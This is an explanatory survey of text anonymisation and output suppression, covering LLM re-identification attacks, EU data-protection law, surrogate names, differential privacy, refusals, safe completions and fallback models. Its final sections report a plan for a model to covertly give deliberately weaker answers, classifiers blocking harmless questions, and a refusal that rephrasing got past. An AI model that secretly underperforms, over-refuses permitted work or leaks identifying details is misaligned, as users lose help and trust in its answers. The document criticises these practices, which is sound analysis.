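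The objection also applies to much of the 2026 study. Lermen and colleagues removed names, links and usernames from the forum posts but deliberately kept employers, cities and interests, so their results on Hacker News and Reddit don't show that data prepared to a good standard is unsafe. The interviews with scientists are harder for El Emam's side to dismiss, because the publisher had removed details for privacy and the program still identified about nine people. Other studies that Lermen and colleagues cite have mixed results. Xin and colleagues found in 2025 that medical notes and chatbot conversations still revealed sensitive facts after commercial software had removed personal details. Nyffenegger and colleagues found in 2024 that even the best language models struggled to identify people in anonymised court decisions.

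El Emam's argument still seems sound for tables with a few columns whose values a publisher has carefully made less precise, but it is much weaker for free text. A standard can list types of detail to remove, but a description of somebody's research project may identify the writer without containing any of them. Removing everything that might identify the writer would often leave too little to be worth publishing. The low success rate in the review also comes from a time when each attempt took an expert's effort, and the need for that effort protected people as much as the quality of the anonymisation did. Lermen and colleagues stress that their system uses the same clues a skilled investigator would notice and mainly reduces the effort required.

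This matters most for data that publishers have already released. They judged it safe against the attackers they could foresee, but anyone who copied it can try again to identify the people in it with every new model. The text of a forum archive from 2010 hasn't changed, but an attacker can now have a model read all of it for a few dollars per person.

### Pseudonymous and anonymous in EU law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, but not to anonymous information. To decide whether a person is identifiable, an organisation has to consider all the means "reasonably likely to be used" to identify them, taking into account cost, time and available technology. The European Data Protection Board's *Anonymisation / pseudonymisation* explains that pseudonymisation makes data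 harder to link to a person without aiming to cut the link completely.

In *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that pseudonymised data is not always personal data for everyone who holds it, as many lawyers had until recently assumed it was. The case, EDPS v SRB, concerned the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks. After taking control of a Spanish bank in 2017, the SRB asked the bank's former shareholders and creditors for comments, and it passed some of the comments to the auditing firm Deloitte in pseudonymised form. Several of these people complained that nobody had told them about this, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, agreed.

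The Court held that a pseudonym can, depending on the circumstances, prevent a recipient from identifying anyone. The same file can then be personal data for the sender, who holds the key, and anonymous for the recipient. As with a treated model, the answer depends on who examines it. The agency still lost on the duty to inform, because the Court judged that duty from the agency's own position when it collected the comments. The case has gone back to the lower court. It arose under a separate regulation for EU institutions, but *Pseudonymised data could fall outside data protection law* (Data Protection Report, 2025) notes that the GDPR defines personal data in essentially the same way and that the ruling applies equally to it.

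In July 2026 the EDPB adopted its draft guidelines on anonymisation, which are to replace advice from 2014. According to the Berliner Datenschutzbeauftragte (2026), the Berlin data protection authority that led the drafting, the public could comment until 30 October. The draft requires the risk of identification to be insignificant in practice, not zero. It proposes three checks: whether any record is unique, whether anyone can link the data to other data about the same person, and whether anyone can infer something about a particular person from it. Data is considered anonymous if it passes all three checks and needs closer examination if it fails any of them.

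To check for inference, the EDPB suggests comparing the released data with a version made without the person's record. If an outsider can infer the same thing from both versions, the inference comes from general knowledge and doesn't count against the release. Unlearning uses a reference model for the same purpose.

Several points in the draft bear on the 2026 study. An attack counts even if it succeeds against only one person, so low recall is no defence, and precision matters more. If an attacker infers one employee's salary correctly but cannot tell which of many guesses is right, the Board does not regard the attack as effective. A system that estimates its confidence in each match removes that protection. The Board also expects AI agents to reduce the time and cost of re-identification, and it warns that anonymous data becomes personal data again once the risk is no longer insignificant.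 Whoever is using the data at that point is responsible for complying with the law. This is difficult for publishers, because advances in other people's technology can change the legal status of data that has itself stayed the same.

The draft also limits what a company can gain from the SRB ruling. In one example, several websites send an advertising firm a code computed from each visitor's device, but no names. The firm uses the codes to follow people from site to site and choose advertisements for them. The Board treats these people as identified, even if the firm never learns their names, because the firm can tell them apart and treat them differently.

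The legislation may also change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a new definition of personal data that would have dealt with pseudonymised data, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The member states dropped it in a February 2026 draft, according to *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. On 21 October they agreed a negotiating position that keeps the existing definition and adds wording on pseudonymisation and on when a person is identifiable. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reported the next day that talks would begin once the European Parliament had agreed its own position.

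### When an AI model counts as anonymous

The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) concludes that language models trained on personal data are not always anonymous and that authorities must decide case by case. The Irish data protection authority had asked whether some developers were right to argue that a model contains no personal data because it contains no table of people. Personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's weights, in a form quite unlike the original text, and people may still be able to extract it.

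A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood that someone can extract personal data about people in the training set directly from it is insignificant, and so is the likelihood of obtaining such data by asking it questions, on purpose or by accident. Both likelihoods take account of all the means reasonably likely to be used. A model built to reproduce personal data, such as one that imitates a particular person's voice, cannot count as anonymous.

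Suppression, such as training a model to refuse questions about private individuals, may satisfy only the condition on questions. The EDPB also wants authorities to consider direct access to the model. It accepts that they may test a model less strictly if only a company's employees use it than if anyone can download it.

Still, the legal test does not require removal, because it covers only what likely attackers could extract. A better extraction method could later reverse the result.

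Developers have a strong reason to seek anonymous status for their models. The Board considers that if a company trained a model on personal data unlawfully but then made the model truly anonymous, the GDPR would not apply to the model's later operation, as long as that operation involved no personal data. The earlier breach would then not make the later use unlawful. An authority that accepts a claim of anonymity too easily may therefore give up much of its power over the model.

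The opinion covers only what a model retains about the people in its training data. The attacks by Lermen and colleagues depended largely on text the attacker supplied. The researchers cannot rule out that the models had memorized some of the forum posts, but giving a model more time to reason improved the results considerably, which memorization alone would not explain. A model that retained nothing about the people in its training data could probably still identify who wrote an unsigned post.

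## Realistic stand-ins: when replacing protects better than deleting

Hospitals that share doctors' notes with researchers use software to find the names in them, because there are too many notes to check by hand. No such software finds every name. How easily a reader can spot the missed names depends on what the hospital puts in place of the ones it finds.

### Hiding in plain sight

Many hospitals replace each name in their notes with a label such as "[NAME]". Suppose a collection of notes contains 1,000 names and the software finds 950. Every name left in the text is then real, so a reader can easily pick out the 50 that the software missed. If the hospital uses realistic false names instead, those 50 are mixed in with 950 false names that look just like them, and a name picked at random is real only 5 percent of the time.

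*Hiding in plain sight* (Carrell, Malin and colleagues, 2013) proposed and named this method. A grant summary for the project, *Scalable and Robust Clinical Text De-Identification Tools*, describes a man who comes for a heart examination with his son Doug. The software finds the father's name and age but misses "Doug". If it replaces the name and age with labels, "Doug" stands out between them, but if it changes them to "Mr. Jones" and "64", a reader has no reason to think that "Doug" is any more real than "Jones".

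A label and a randomly chosen false name protect the names the software finds equally well, since neither depends on the original. False names have an advantage only for the names the software misses. Those names are still in the file, so the method hides them but doesn't remove them.

In a pilot study, Carrell and colleagues had two trained record reviewers and an informatics specialist read 81 notes in which realistic stand-ins had replaced the identifiers that software found. The readers failed to spot about 90 percent of the identifiers the software had missed. If software finds 95 percent of identifiers and readers overlook 90 percent of the rest, 99.5 percent are protected. To reach that level on its own, the software would have to miss only a tenth as many identifiers.

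Labels can also be the weaker choice when someone trains a model on the notes. *Exploring the Privacy-Preserving Properties of Word Embeddings* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2020) studies word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers based on the words that tend to appear near it. The researchers deleted 99 percent of the patients' names from 400,000 consultation notes, to imitate good name-removal software, and computed embeddings from the remaining text. First names and surnames that belong together tend to have related numbers, and by comparing these the researchers rebuilt up to 411 of 600 full names that had stayed in the text. This put at most 0.6 percent of all patients at risk, and fewer still could be linked to a diagnosis. The researchers recommend false names, which would fill the model's vocabulary with people who do not exist, but they describe this as a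 promising alternative rather than a proven one.

Stanford's medical school uses the method on a database of more than 3.4 million patients, as Callahan, Ashley and colleagues (2023) describe in *The Stanford Medicine data science ecosystem for clinical and translational research*. Its software matched false names to the patient's sex but not ethnicity, so a real name the software missed may sometimes fit the rest of a note better than the false ones do. Stanford still classes the treated notes as high-risk data. Researchers may use them only on secure computers and must promise not to try to identify anyone.

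### How often attackers find the real names

Largely the same team that ran the pilot study later gave four readers a harder task. The readers knew that some identifiers in 200 notes from two healthcare organisations were real, and they tried aggressively to find them. On average, they found 27 percent of the missed identifiers and 23 percent of the missed patient names, and 37 percent of their guesses were correct. Roughly 70 percent of the missed identifiers stayed hidden, a smaller share than in the pilot. Readers who worked at the organisation the notes came from did better than outsiders, probably because they recognised local names and places.

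In a study published the year before, the team had tested what it called a *parrot attack*, in which the attacker imitates the hospital. The attacker, who has only the released notes, marks everything in half of them that looks like an identifier, real or false, and trains a detector on the result. Nearly all the marked items are false ones that the hospital's software put in place of the identifiers it found. The new detector therefore learns to find identifiers where the hospital's software found them, and tends to miss the kinds that the software missed. The attacker then runs the detector on the other half of the notes and looks for identifiers that the detector didn't mark. These are likely to be real, because the hospital's software probably missed them too and so never replaced them.

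In a test on 800 notes, the attacker correctly picked out 211 of 310 missed identifiers (68 percent) but also flagged 191 stand-ins as real, so only slightly more than half of the flags were right. With labels in place of the stand-ins, the attacker could have found all 310 by reading, with no false alarms. The stand-ins still helped, but much less than the pilot study suggested.

### One false name or many

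Most software gives a patient the same false name throughout a note, which keeps the text readable. *A Markov Chain Replacement Strategy for Surrogate Identifiers* (Osborne, Trotter and colleagues, 2025) points out that this undoes much of the protection. If the patient appears as Keller five times and Weber once, a reader who knows that the software repeats one false name can tell that "Weber" is a real name it missed.

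The paper compares three surrogate mappings. *Consistent* replacement uses one false name throughout the note. *Random* replacement draws a new one for every mention. *Markov* replacement draws a name for the first mention. For each later mention, it repeats the previous name or draws a new one, with equal probability. The name comes from the Markov chain, a random process in which each step depends only on the one before.

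Osborne and colleagues count a note as leaking if the software's misses outnumber the appearances of the most frequent false name. The patient's name is usually the most common name in a note, so a reader looking for it would start with the name that appears most. Under consistent replacement, any miss counts as a leak.

Suppose a note mentions Anna Weber by surname six times and the software finds five of them.

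| Replacement | What the note now contains | Most uses of one false name | Leak? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | [NAME] five times, Weber once | none | Yes |
| Consistent | Keller five times, Weber once | 5 | Yes |
| Random | Keller, Vogt, Lang, Brandt, Haas and Weber once each | 1 | No |
| Markov | Vogt three times, Keller twice, Weber once | 3 | No |

If the software misses two mentions, "Weber" appears twice. Random replacement then fails, because no false name appears more than once. Markov replacement usually still works. It fills the other four mentions in one of eight equally likely patterns of repeating a name or drawing a new one. In six of these patterns, at least one false name appears two or three times. Of the other two, one has four different names and the other has the same name four times, which looks just like consistent replacement.

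The order of the names matters too. If the repeats stayed next to each other, a real name in the middle of a run of "Vogt" would stand out. *BRATsynthetic* (Osborne, O'Leary and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the study, explains that the software therefore scatters the repeats through the note.

Osborne and colleagues estimated the effect on 3,617 documents about 165 patients of an Alabama hospital system. They counted the identifiers in each document that could expose a patient on their own, such as names, phone numbers and record numbers. They then simulated the software missing some of these at random and averaged the results of 1,000 runs. At a miss rate of 0.1 percent, 27.1 percent of the documents leaked under consistent replacement and 0.1 percent under Markov replacement.

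The abstract of the 2025 paper also reports a fall from 94.2 to 57.7 percent at a miss rate of 0.5 percent. This is almost certainly a slip for 5 percent, the rate in the 2022 version. The paper shows its leak rates only in charts, but a short calculation settles the matter. Under consistent replacement, a document with n identifiers leaks with probability

1 − (1 − m)ⁿ,

where m is the miss rate. The documents contain 388.5 such identifiers on average. With m at 0.5 percent, a document with that many leaks 86 percent of the time. The curve flattens as n grows, so the average over documents of different lengths cannot be higher than that. A leak rate of 94.2 percent is therefore impossible at 0.5 percent, but plausible at 5 percent.

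Markov replacement nearly eliminates leaks when the software misses very few identifiers, but more than half of the documents still leak when it misses one in 20. The number of misses grows in proportion to the number of mentions, whereas the longest run of one false name grows by only about one each time the mentions double. In a document with 400 mentions of a name, the longest run is typically eight or nine. Software with a 1 percent miss rate would leave about four real mentions, few enough for the run to hide, but at 5 percent it would leave about 20.

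The Alabama documents also make the benefit look larger than it would be in many hospitals. Every page had a footer with the patient's name and record number, so the software had hundreds of chances to miss one. Discharge summaries in MIMIC, a widely used public collection, had only 6.8 critical identifiers on average. At a miss rate of 0.1 percent, fewer than one in 100 of those summaries would leak even under consistent replacement. A hospital with such footers could first strip them out with a simple rule.

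### What the leak rule does not measure

The percentages come from a model of leaking that Osborne and colleagues devised; nobody tried to find the real names in those documents. A note that passes may still help a reader find a real name. In the random row of the table, anyone who suspects a missed name has only six surnames to check. An attacker can also use clues other than frequency, such as an email address that resembles one of the names. The software draws its false names from a public list, so a surname that is not on the list must be real. Osborne and colleagues plan to let hospitals supply private lists, and say the method still needs testing against parrot attacks and language models.

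Simancek and Vydiswaran (2024), in *Handling Name Errors of a BERT-Based Text De-Identification System*, came somewhat closer to real conditions by using the names a detector actually missed in real discharge summaries. They tested the detector on 80 summaries at a time, and it found about 88 percent of the words that made up names. They counted a note as leaking if its most frequent name was the patient's. Random replacement leaked in 13.1 percent of notes and Markov replacement in 3.8 percent. This supports the ranking of the two schemes, but the test again assumes an attacker who only counts names.

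Changing a patient's name in the middle of a note makes it harder to tell who is who, which matters if the note also mentions relatives. This seems to affect software only slightly. Osborne and colleagues trained a language model to decide whether a condition in a note belonged to the patient or to someone else, and it did about as well when names changed within a note as it did with the original names. Some older programs made a few more errors. One that searched for genetic markers gave different results in five of 144 documents, partly because it confused "ER" for emergency room with "ER" for estrogen receptor.

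### Recognising people without their names

Even with a false name, the rest of a text can identify the person. Patsakis and Lykousas (2023), in *Man vs the machine in the struggle for effective text anonymisation*, tested this with 1,080 short descriptions of 20 celebrities, written by volunteers for an earlier study. In one description, software had replaced the name, the band and the dates with labels. Many readers would still think of Mick Jagger, because the text described a rock band's lead singer who was famous for his dancing and was the subject of a song by another group.

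Osborne and colleagues describe an experiment in which the language model GPT-3 identified the celebrity in 72.6 percent of the descriptions. When the researchers put in consistent false names, it identified none, but after a simple change to the wording of the request, it identified 69.44 percent. Nearly all the protection disappeared because the false names had misled the model without removing the details that identified the celebrity.

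Celebrities are an extreme case, because GPT-3's training data probably included a great deal about all of them. *Conundrum of Trustworthy Research on Attacking Personally Identifiable Information Removal Techniques* (2026) argues that studies of such attacks probably overestimate their success for similar reasons, and that only truly private data would allow a fair test. The objection is a good one for ordinary patients, who are unlikely to appear in a model's training data. It is weaker when an attacker can search for the missing background, as the program that Lermen and colleagues tested on forum users did.

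Developers have mostly tested anonymisation software on whether it finds particular identifiers, such as names. *RAT-Bench* (Krčo, Yao and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes measuring how likely someone is to be re-identified from the anonymised text. A tool could find every name and still do badly on such a test.

### Randomised response

False names protect a patient only until someone finds a better way to tell them from real ones. *Randomised response*, another kind of random replacement, limits what even the most capable attacker can learn from the result. Survey researchers devised it in the 1960s for questions that people may not want to answer honestly.

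Suppose a clinic asks people whether they have ever had tuberculosis. Each person secretly tosses a coin. On heads, they answer truthfully. On tails, they toss again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Each answer is therefore true with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4.

Someone who has had tuberculosis says "yes" three-quarters of the time, and someone who has not says it a quarter of the time. By Bayes' rule, a reader who sees a "yes" should update as follows:

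odds afterwards = odds before × (3/4) / (1/4) = 3 × odds before.

A "yes" multiplies the odds that Anna Weber had had tuberculosis by 3, and a "no" divides them by 3. A "yes" therefore raises a reader's estimate from 1 percent to about 2.9 percent, or from 50 percent to 75 percent. Mutual information is not zero (it is about 0.19 bits in the 50 percent case), so this is not removal. But as long as the coin tosses stay secret, the factor of 3 holds whatever the reader already knows and however much computing power or how good a language model they have, because the limit comes from the coin tosses.

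The clinic can still estimate how common the disease is. If a share p of the respondents have had it, the expected share of "yes" answers is 1/4 + p/2. If 30 percent answer "yes", the clinic estimates p at 10 percent. The coin tosses make this estimate less precise. Together with sampling error, they typically throw it off by about 0.9 percentage points with 10,000 respondents and by about nine with 100.

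### Differential privacy

*Differential privacy* generalises this limit to any way of releasing data. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in one person's record, and let M be the random procedure that turns a dataset into a published result. M is ε-differentially private if, for every possible result t,

P(M(D) = t) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) = t).

No result may be more than e^ε times as likely with one version of the person's record as with another. A smaller ε gives stronger protection. For the tuberculosis survey, e^ε is 3, so ε is about 1.1.

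A fixed replacement rule cannot offer a limit of this kind unless it gives every diagnosis the same stand-in, which leaves researchers nothing to study. Suppose the clerk always writes "asthma" for tuberculosis and "migraine" for epilepsy. Then "asthma" has probability 1 for a tuberculosis patient and 0 for an epilepsy patient. No finite factor can bound the ratio between those probabilities, and a reader who knows the rule and sees "asthma" can be certain that the patient does not have epilepsy. Random replacement can keep the released data useful while limiting what it reveals about each person.

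Not every random rule has this property. If there are four possible diagnoses and a clerk always writes one of the three wrong ones at random, a reader can rule out whatever the note says. To keep the odds between any two diagnoses from shifting by more than a factor of 3, the clerk could write the true one half the time and each of the others a sixth of the time. This limit requires the clerk to write the truth more often. A reader who believed the note would then be right half the time, compared with a third for the best guess under the first rule. A rule that limits how far the odds can move can therefore make guesses succeed more often.

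The guarantee also weakens with repetition. If the clinic asks the same person five times, with fresh coin tosses each time, the limit grows from 3 to 3⁵, or 243. The clinic can avoid this by reusing the first answer. Differential privacy limits only what a person's own record reveals about them. Tuberculosis is infectious, so a reader may learn something about Anna Weber from her family's answers even if she never took part. The European Data Protection Board makes a similar distinction in its check for inference.

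False names in medical notes have no such guarantee, even when software picks them at random. Suppose the software misses 1 percent of mentions and replaces the rest with names from a list of 1,000 that includes "Weber". Any given mention then reads "Weber" about 1.1 percent of the time if that is the patient's name, and about 0.1 percent of the time if it isn't. One appearance of "Weber" multiplies the odds that it is the patient's name by about 11, and two multiply them by about 120. If "Weber" is not on the list, a single appearance proves that it is the patient's name.

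The hospital cannot choose these factors the way a survey designer chooses the coin, because they depend on how often its software fails, which it can only estimate. *Scalable Iterative Classification for Sanitizing Large-Scale Datasets* points out that both k-anonymity and differential privacy assume publishers know from the outset where the identifiers are. That is true of a table of survey answers but not of a doctor's note, where the names that most need protection are the ones the software missed.

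## Refusing, cutting or rewriting a model's answer

A developer's last opportunity to hide dangerous knowledge is just before a model's answer reaches the user. Any method used at this point is suppression, because it leaves the model's weights unchanged. The methods differ in how much they reveal and how much they mislead the user.

### Four ways to change an answer

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how thieves steal a certain car without its key, and the developer does not want the chatbot to explain the procedure. The developer can train the model to handle such questions differently, or add a filter, a separate program that checks the question or the draft answer. With either method, the system can respond in four ways.

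| Action | What the system does | What the user sees | What the reply gives away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Sends a standard message and no answer | "I can't help with that" | That the request triggered a safeguard |
| Cut | Deletes the dangerous passages | An answer with gaps | Where the gaps are, perhaps their length, and everything left in |
| Rewrite | Answers in general terms | An overview of common methods and how owners can protect their cars | The general facts, and roughly where the detail stops |
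| Substitute | Gives a harmless or false answer | An answer that looks complete | Nothing, unless the user can recognise or check it |

A refusal that depends only on the question reveals nothing about the answer, because the system would refuse no matter what the answer was. A filter that reads the draft answer reveals slightly more, because when it blocks a draft, the user learns that the model had produced something the filter classed as dangerous.

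Cutting fails if readers can work out what is missing from the remaining text. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, gave anonymised interviews to language models, most of which could search the web, and asked them to identify the speakers. The interviews were synthetic but built from public facts about real people. In one test, the researchers also told the models not to identify anyone. The models then withheld the name in 989 of 1,716 responses, but in 58 percent of those they still described the person in detail. One response left out the name but gave two institutions and an unusual job title, which would be enough to look the person up.

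A substitute can leak too if the user knows the surrogate mapping, as in the example of the World Health Organization's founding year.

### Safe completions

OpenAI used to train its chatbots either to answer a question fully or to refuse it, depending on what the user seemed to intend. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) gives an example of this failing, in which OpenAI's model o3 refused a request that sounded malicious but fully answered the same request when it was phrased in neutral technical language. Intent is an especially poor guide for *dual-use* questions, whose answers have both legitimate and harmful uses.

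OpenAI's alternative, *safe completion*, is to judge the answer instead of the user. The model should help as much as it can without making harm materially easier. For example, it may describe common methods of car theft in broad terms but not give instructions. If the user openly states a harmful purpose, it should refuse to give even the overview. The company used this approach in all its GPT-5 models, released in August 2025.

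Training has two stages. The model first learns from examples to choose between a full answer, a general answer without practical detail, and a refusal that gives a brief reason and suggests safe alternatives. In the second stage it produces its own answers, and a reward steers it towards better ones. Each answer gets a safety score s and a helpfulness score h, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is

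r = h × s.

Helpfulness includes support for the user's broader goals, so a refusal with good alternatives can score well. With invented scores, the car question might work out like this:

| Answer | h | s | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| General overview | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Overview with slightly too much detail | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 |

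As the last row shows, a minor violation can score higher than a fully safe answer if it is sufficiently more helpful. Scoring every violation zero would prevent this, but it would also remove the incentive to choose a minor violation over a severe one.

Yuan and colleagues made two comparisons, using about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The controlled comparison used two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training. The safe-completion version was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on the rest, apart from a small decline on malicious requests for help with wrongdoing. In the other comparison, GPT-5 Thinking gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. Those two models differ in many other ways, so the improvement can't all be attributed to safe completions.

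The same caution applies to the most striking result, which comes from 620 prompts related to biological risk. Graders rated the potential harm as moderate or high in 14.7 percent of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers, compared with 42.7 percent of o3's. In the controlled comparison, the two versions were equally safe on these prompts, and the safe-completion version scored about half a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale.

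Some of the gain in helpfulness comes from the graders' scale, which gives a bare refusal the lowest possible mark. Better evidence comes from human reviewers, who compared pairs of answers to 2,000 prompts without seeing OpenAI's rules. In the controlled comparison, they found the safe-completion answer more helpful in 53 percent of cases and the other answer more helpful in 30 percent. They rated 90 percent of the safe-completion answers safe, compared with 87 percent of the others.

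Later work has tried to keep refusals firm. *ALTSTEER* (2026) has the model refuse the same requests but adds an explanation and constructive alternatives.

### Falling back to a weaker model

Anthropic chose a different kind of substitute in June 2026. It released Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted partners and Claude Fable 5 to the public with extra safeguards. The two have the same weights, according to their *System Card* (2026), so the public model contains everything the restricted one does.

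Fable 5's safeguards are classifiers that look for certain topics, including cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. When one triggers in Anthropic's own apps, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the app notifies the user. Programmers who connect their own software to Fable 5 get a refusal with a stated reason, unless they have opted for the fallback. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, again describes one model in two forms with different levels of safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes safeguards adapted to what each of three models can do.

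When a safeguard triggers, Fable 5 users still get a real answer, but from a less capable model. In a statement quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Anthropic argued that this is far better than a refusal and said that more than 95 percent of sessions involved no fallback. Fallback can be much more common in technical work. On Terminal-Bench, a set of coding tasks, 20.9 percent of Fable 5's attempts triggered a safeguard. It scored 84.3 percent, between Opus 4.8's 82.7 and Mythos 5's 88.0.

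The classifiers also stopped some harmless questions. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that "What is protein?" triggered the fallback just after the release. In August Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research, because requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model.

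### When harmless answers add up

A filter that checks each reply separately can miss what several replies reveal together. Suppose a clinic's chatbot must not disclose Anna Weber's diagnosis, and a user considers four illnesses equally likely. One reply mentions the department that treated her, which rules out two. Another mentions the precautions her visitors had to take, which makes tuberculosis 90 percent likely. Neither reply names an illness, so a filter that looks for diagnoses lets both through.

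Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, measure how far a whole set of replies shifts an observer's belief in the forbidden answer. If the observer gives that answer probability p beforehand and p′ afterwards, the *impermissible information leakage* is

p′ log₂ (p′ / p).

The clinic's first reply raises the probability from 25 to 50 percent and leaks 0.5 bits. Together, the two replies raise it to 90 percent and leak about 1.7 bits.

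The p′ in front of the logarithm weights the result by how confident the observer ends up. Without it, a rise from 0.1 to 0.9 percent would count as much as a rise from 10 to 90 percent, because both are ninefold. The weighting makes the smaller rise count as about 0.03 bits and the larger as about 2.9.

Unlike mutual information, this measure counts only belief in forbidden answers. A reply that convinces the user that Weber has asthma counts as safe. A convincing false answer can therefore satisfy the measure perfectly, but only while the user believes the answer.

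To guarantee safety, the developer has to limit the expected leakage per reply to some amount ε, whatever the user asks and for every prior belief the developer allows for. Over k replies the leakage is then at most kε, plus an extra term if the replies depend on one another in certain ways. Glukhov and colleagues describe a simple mechanism that keeps to the limit, based on randomised response. With probability t the user gets the model's answer, and otherwise an empty reply. If the worst single answer would leak L bits on average, the developer sets

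t = ε / L,

or 1 if the result is larger. An empty reply is useless, so the usefulness of the chatbot falls to a fraction t of what it was. Suppose the developer will tolerate 1 bit over 20 replies, which makes ε 0.05, and L is 0.5. Then t is 0.1, and nine out of ten questions to which the mechanism applies get no answer.

A more sophisticated mechanism could do better, but Glukhov and colleagues prove a limit that applies to every mechanism. An honest user can learn at most ε from a reply, plus an amount that depends on how much the user's question differs from the forbidden one and another that depends on how much the reply supports permitted conclusions. People whose legitimate work is close to the forbidden subject, such as the biologists who could not use Fable 5, lose the most.

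No developer could calculate L for a real chatbot, because that would require a complete list of forbidden questions and a way to find the most revealing reply to anyone who might ask. The theorem is more useful for explaining why filters cannot be both fully safe and fully useful. Bogen and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without the mathematics, arguing that filters can't control what people later do with a model's outputs because that would require predicting every possible use. The safe-completion tests do not address this problem either, because the graders assessed each answer separately.

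### Rewriting text to hide its author

Small clues in what people write about themselves can also combine to reveal personal information. One online comment mentioned walking by to see the "left shark" after final exams. The comment doesn't include a place name, but "left shark" refers to the 2015 Super Bowl halftime show in Glendale, Arizona, so a model can infer where the writer lived. Software that only looks for names and addresses would leave the comment unchanged.

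The example comes from *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024). One model tries to infer personal attributes, such as age, occupation and location, from such clues and explains its reasoning. Another then deletes the clues or makes them vaguer. The two repeat this for several rounds.

The researchers tested the method on comments from 426 Reddit profiles, with GPT-4 as the attacker. It inferred 86.7 percent of the attributes correctly from the original text and 66.3 percent after a commercial Microsoft tool had anonymised it. After five rounds of rewriting, it got 41.6 percent right. The feedback helped, because a model that rewrote the text without it did worse after five rounds than the pair did after two. Precise details were easiest to hide. After three rounds, the attacker inferred the right city in only 1.3 percent of cases, but the right country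 in 46.1 percent.

In a study with 50 participants, most judges considered 93 percent of the rewritten texts usable as replacements for the originals, compared with 37 percent of those from the commercial tool. But the privacy figures depend on the attacker, and Staab and colleagues do not guarantee privacy against a more capable one.

Someone who wants to keep a text private may not want to send it to a company's model for rewriting. Staab and colleagues found that models people can run themselves also outperformed the commercial tool. But *Look Twice before You Leap* (2025) warns that this kind of rewriting often ruins a text's usefulness when done by smaller local models.

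In *IncogniText*, Frikha, Walha and colleagues (2024) add false clues instead of only removing true ones. For example, a 30-year-old's post might be changed to suggest that the writer is 45. On 525 synthetic conversations, this reduced the attacker's accuracy from 71.2 percent to 7.2 percent, compared with a reduction to 43.2 percent for their reproduction of Staab's method. The usefulness score was lower, at 92.2 out of 100 against 98.8, partly because the model that graded the texts counted the planted clues as errors.

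The 7.2 percent figure probably overstates the protection, because it is based on an attacker who believes the clues. An attacker who knows that the tool always suggests a wrong value can rule that value out. The tool could prevent this by choosing the value at random, so that it is sometimes the true one, but it would then do worse on the test.

In *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026), Yan, Liang and colleagues combine rewriting with text that makes a language model decline to guess personal attributes. They report that the accuracy of open models' guesses fell from around 50 percent to below 5 percent. The text that triggers refusals would not stop a human reader from guessing.

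Wen and Li directly compared cutting details and replacing them with false ones, using 143 of their interviews. They averaged the results over 12 model configurations, 11 of which had web search.

| Treatment | Characters changed | Speakers identified |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 75.1% |
| Masking names and similar items | 0.42% | 62.0% |
| Masking, then paraphrasing | 1.50% | 45.9% |
| Cutting passages that a model judged identifying | 2.64% | 35.1% |
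| Replacing identifying details with false ones | 0.85% | 34.2% |

Inserting false details protected the speakers about as well as cutting did and took a third as much editing. But the comparison favours false details, because the model that inserted them had a list of true facts about each person, while the model that chose the cuts had only the interview. Some attackers noticed that the false details contradicted the rest of an interview, dismissed them as transcription errors and still named the right person.

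### Should a model give false answers?

Anthropic briefly tried secretly substituting weaker answers in Fable 5. According to the original system card, quoted in Willison (2026), *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, the model would give users less effective help with building frontier language models without telling them. Its answers would be deliberately worse than it could give, though not necessarily false. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic.

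Researchers objected within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the critics included people who usually side with Anthropic on safety. The company apologised the next day and switched to the visible fallback it already used for biology and cybersecurity.

The best argument for hiding a safeguard is in Anthropic's explanation, which Willison (2026) reproduces in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. Users can probe a visible safeguard to find its limits, so it has to be robust, and making it robust takes time. A hidden safeguard can be narrower and stop fewer harmless requests. A false answer might also waste an attacker's time, whereas an attacker who gets a refusal knows at once to look elsewhere.

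The argument against giving false answers starts with the people whom a filter flags by mistake. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous, and a filter catches 95 percent of the dangerous requests but also flags 1 percent of the harmless ones. Out of 100,000 requests, it flags 95 dangerous ones and 999 harmless ones, so about 91 percent of the flagged requests are harmless. Users who are refused know they didn't get an answer, but users given a false answer may act on wrong information about a medicine or a machine, and they have no reason to complain or ask elsewhere. Anthropic's narrow targeting would reduce the number of such cases, but users could not check how often they occurred.

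Hidden substitution also makes every other answer less trustworthy, because a user who gets a poor answer cannot tell whether the model failed or the answer was substituted. Critics of Fable 5 worried that researchers could no longer measure the model's abilities. A capable attacker can test an answer or compare it with another source, so false answers are likely to work best on people who know too little to check them.

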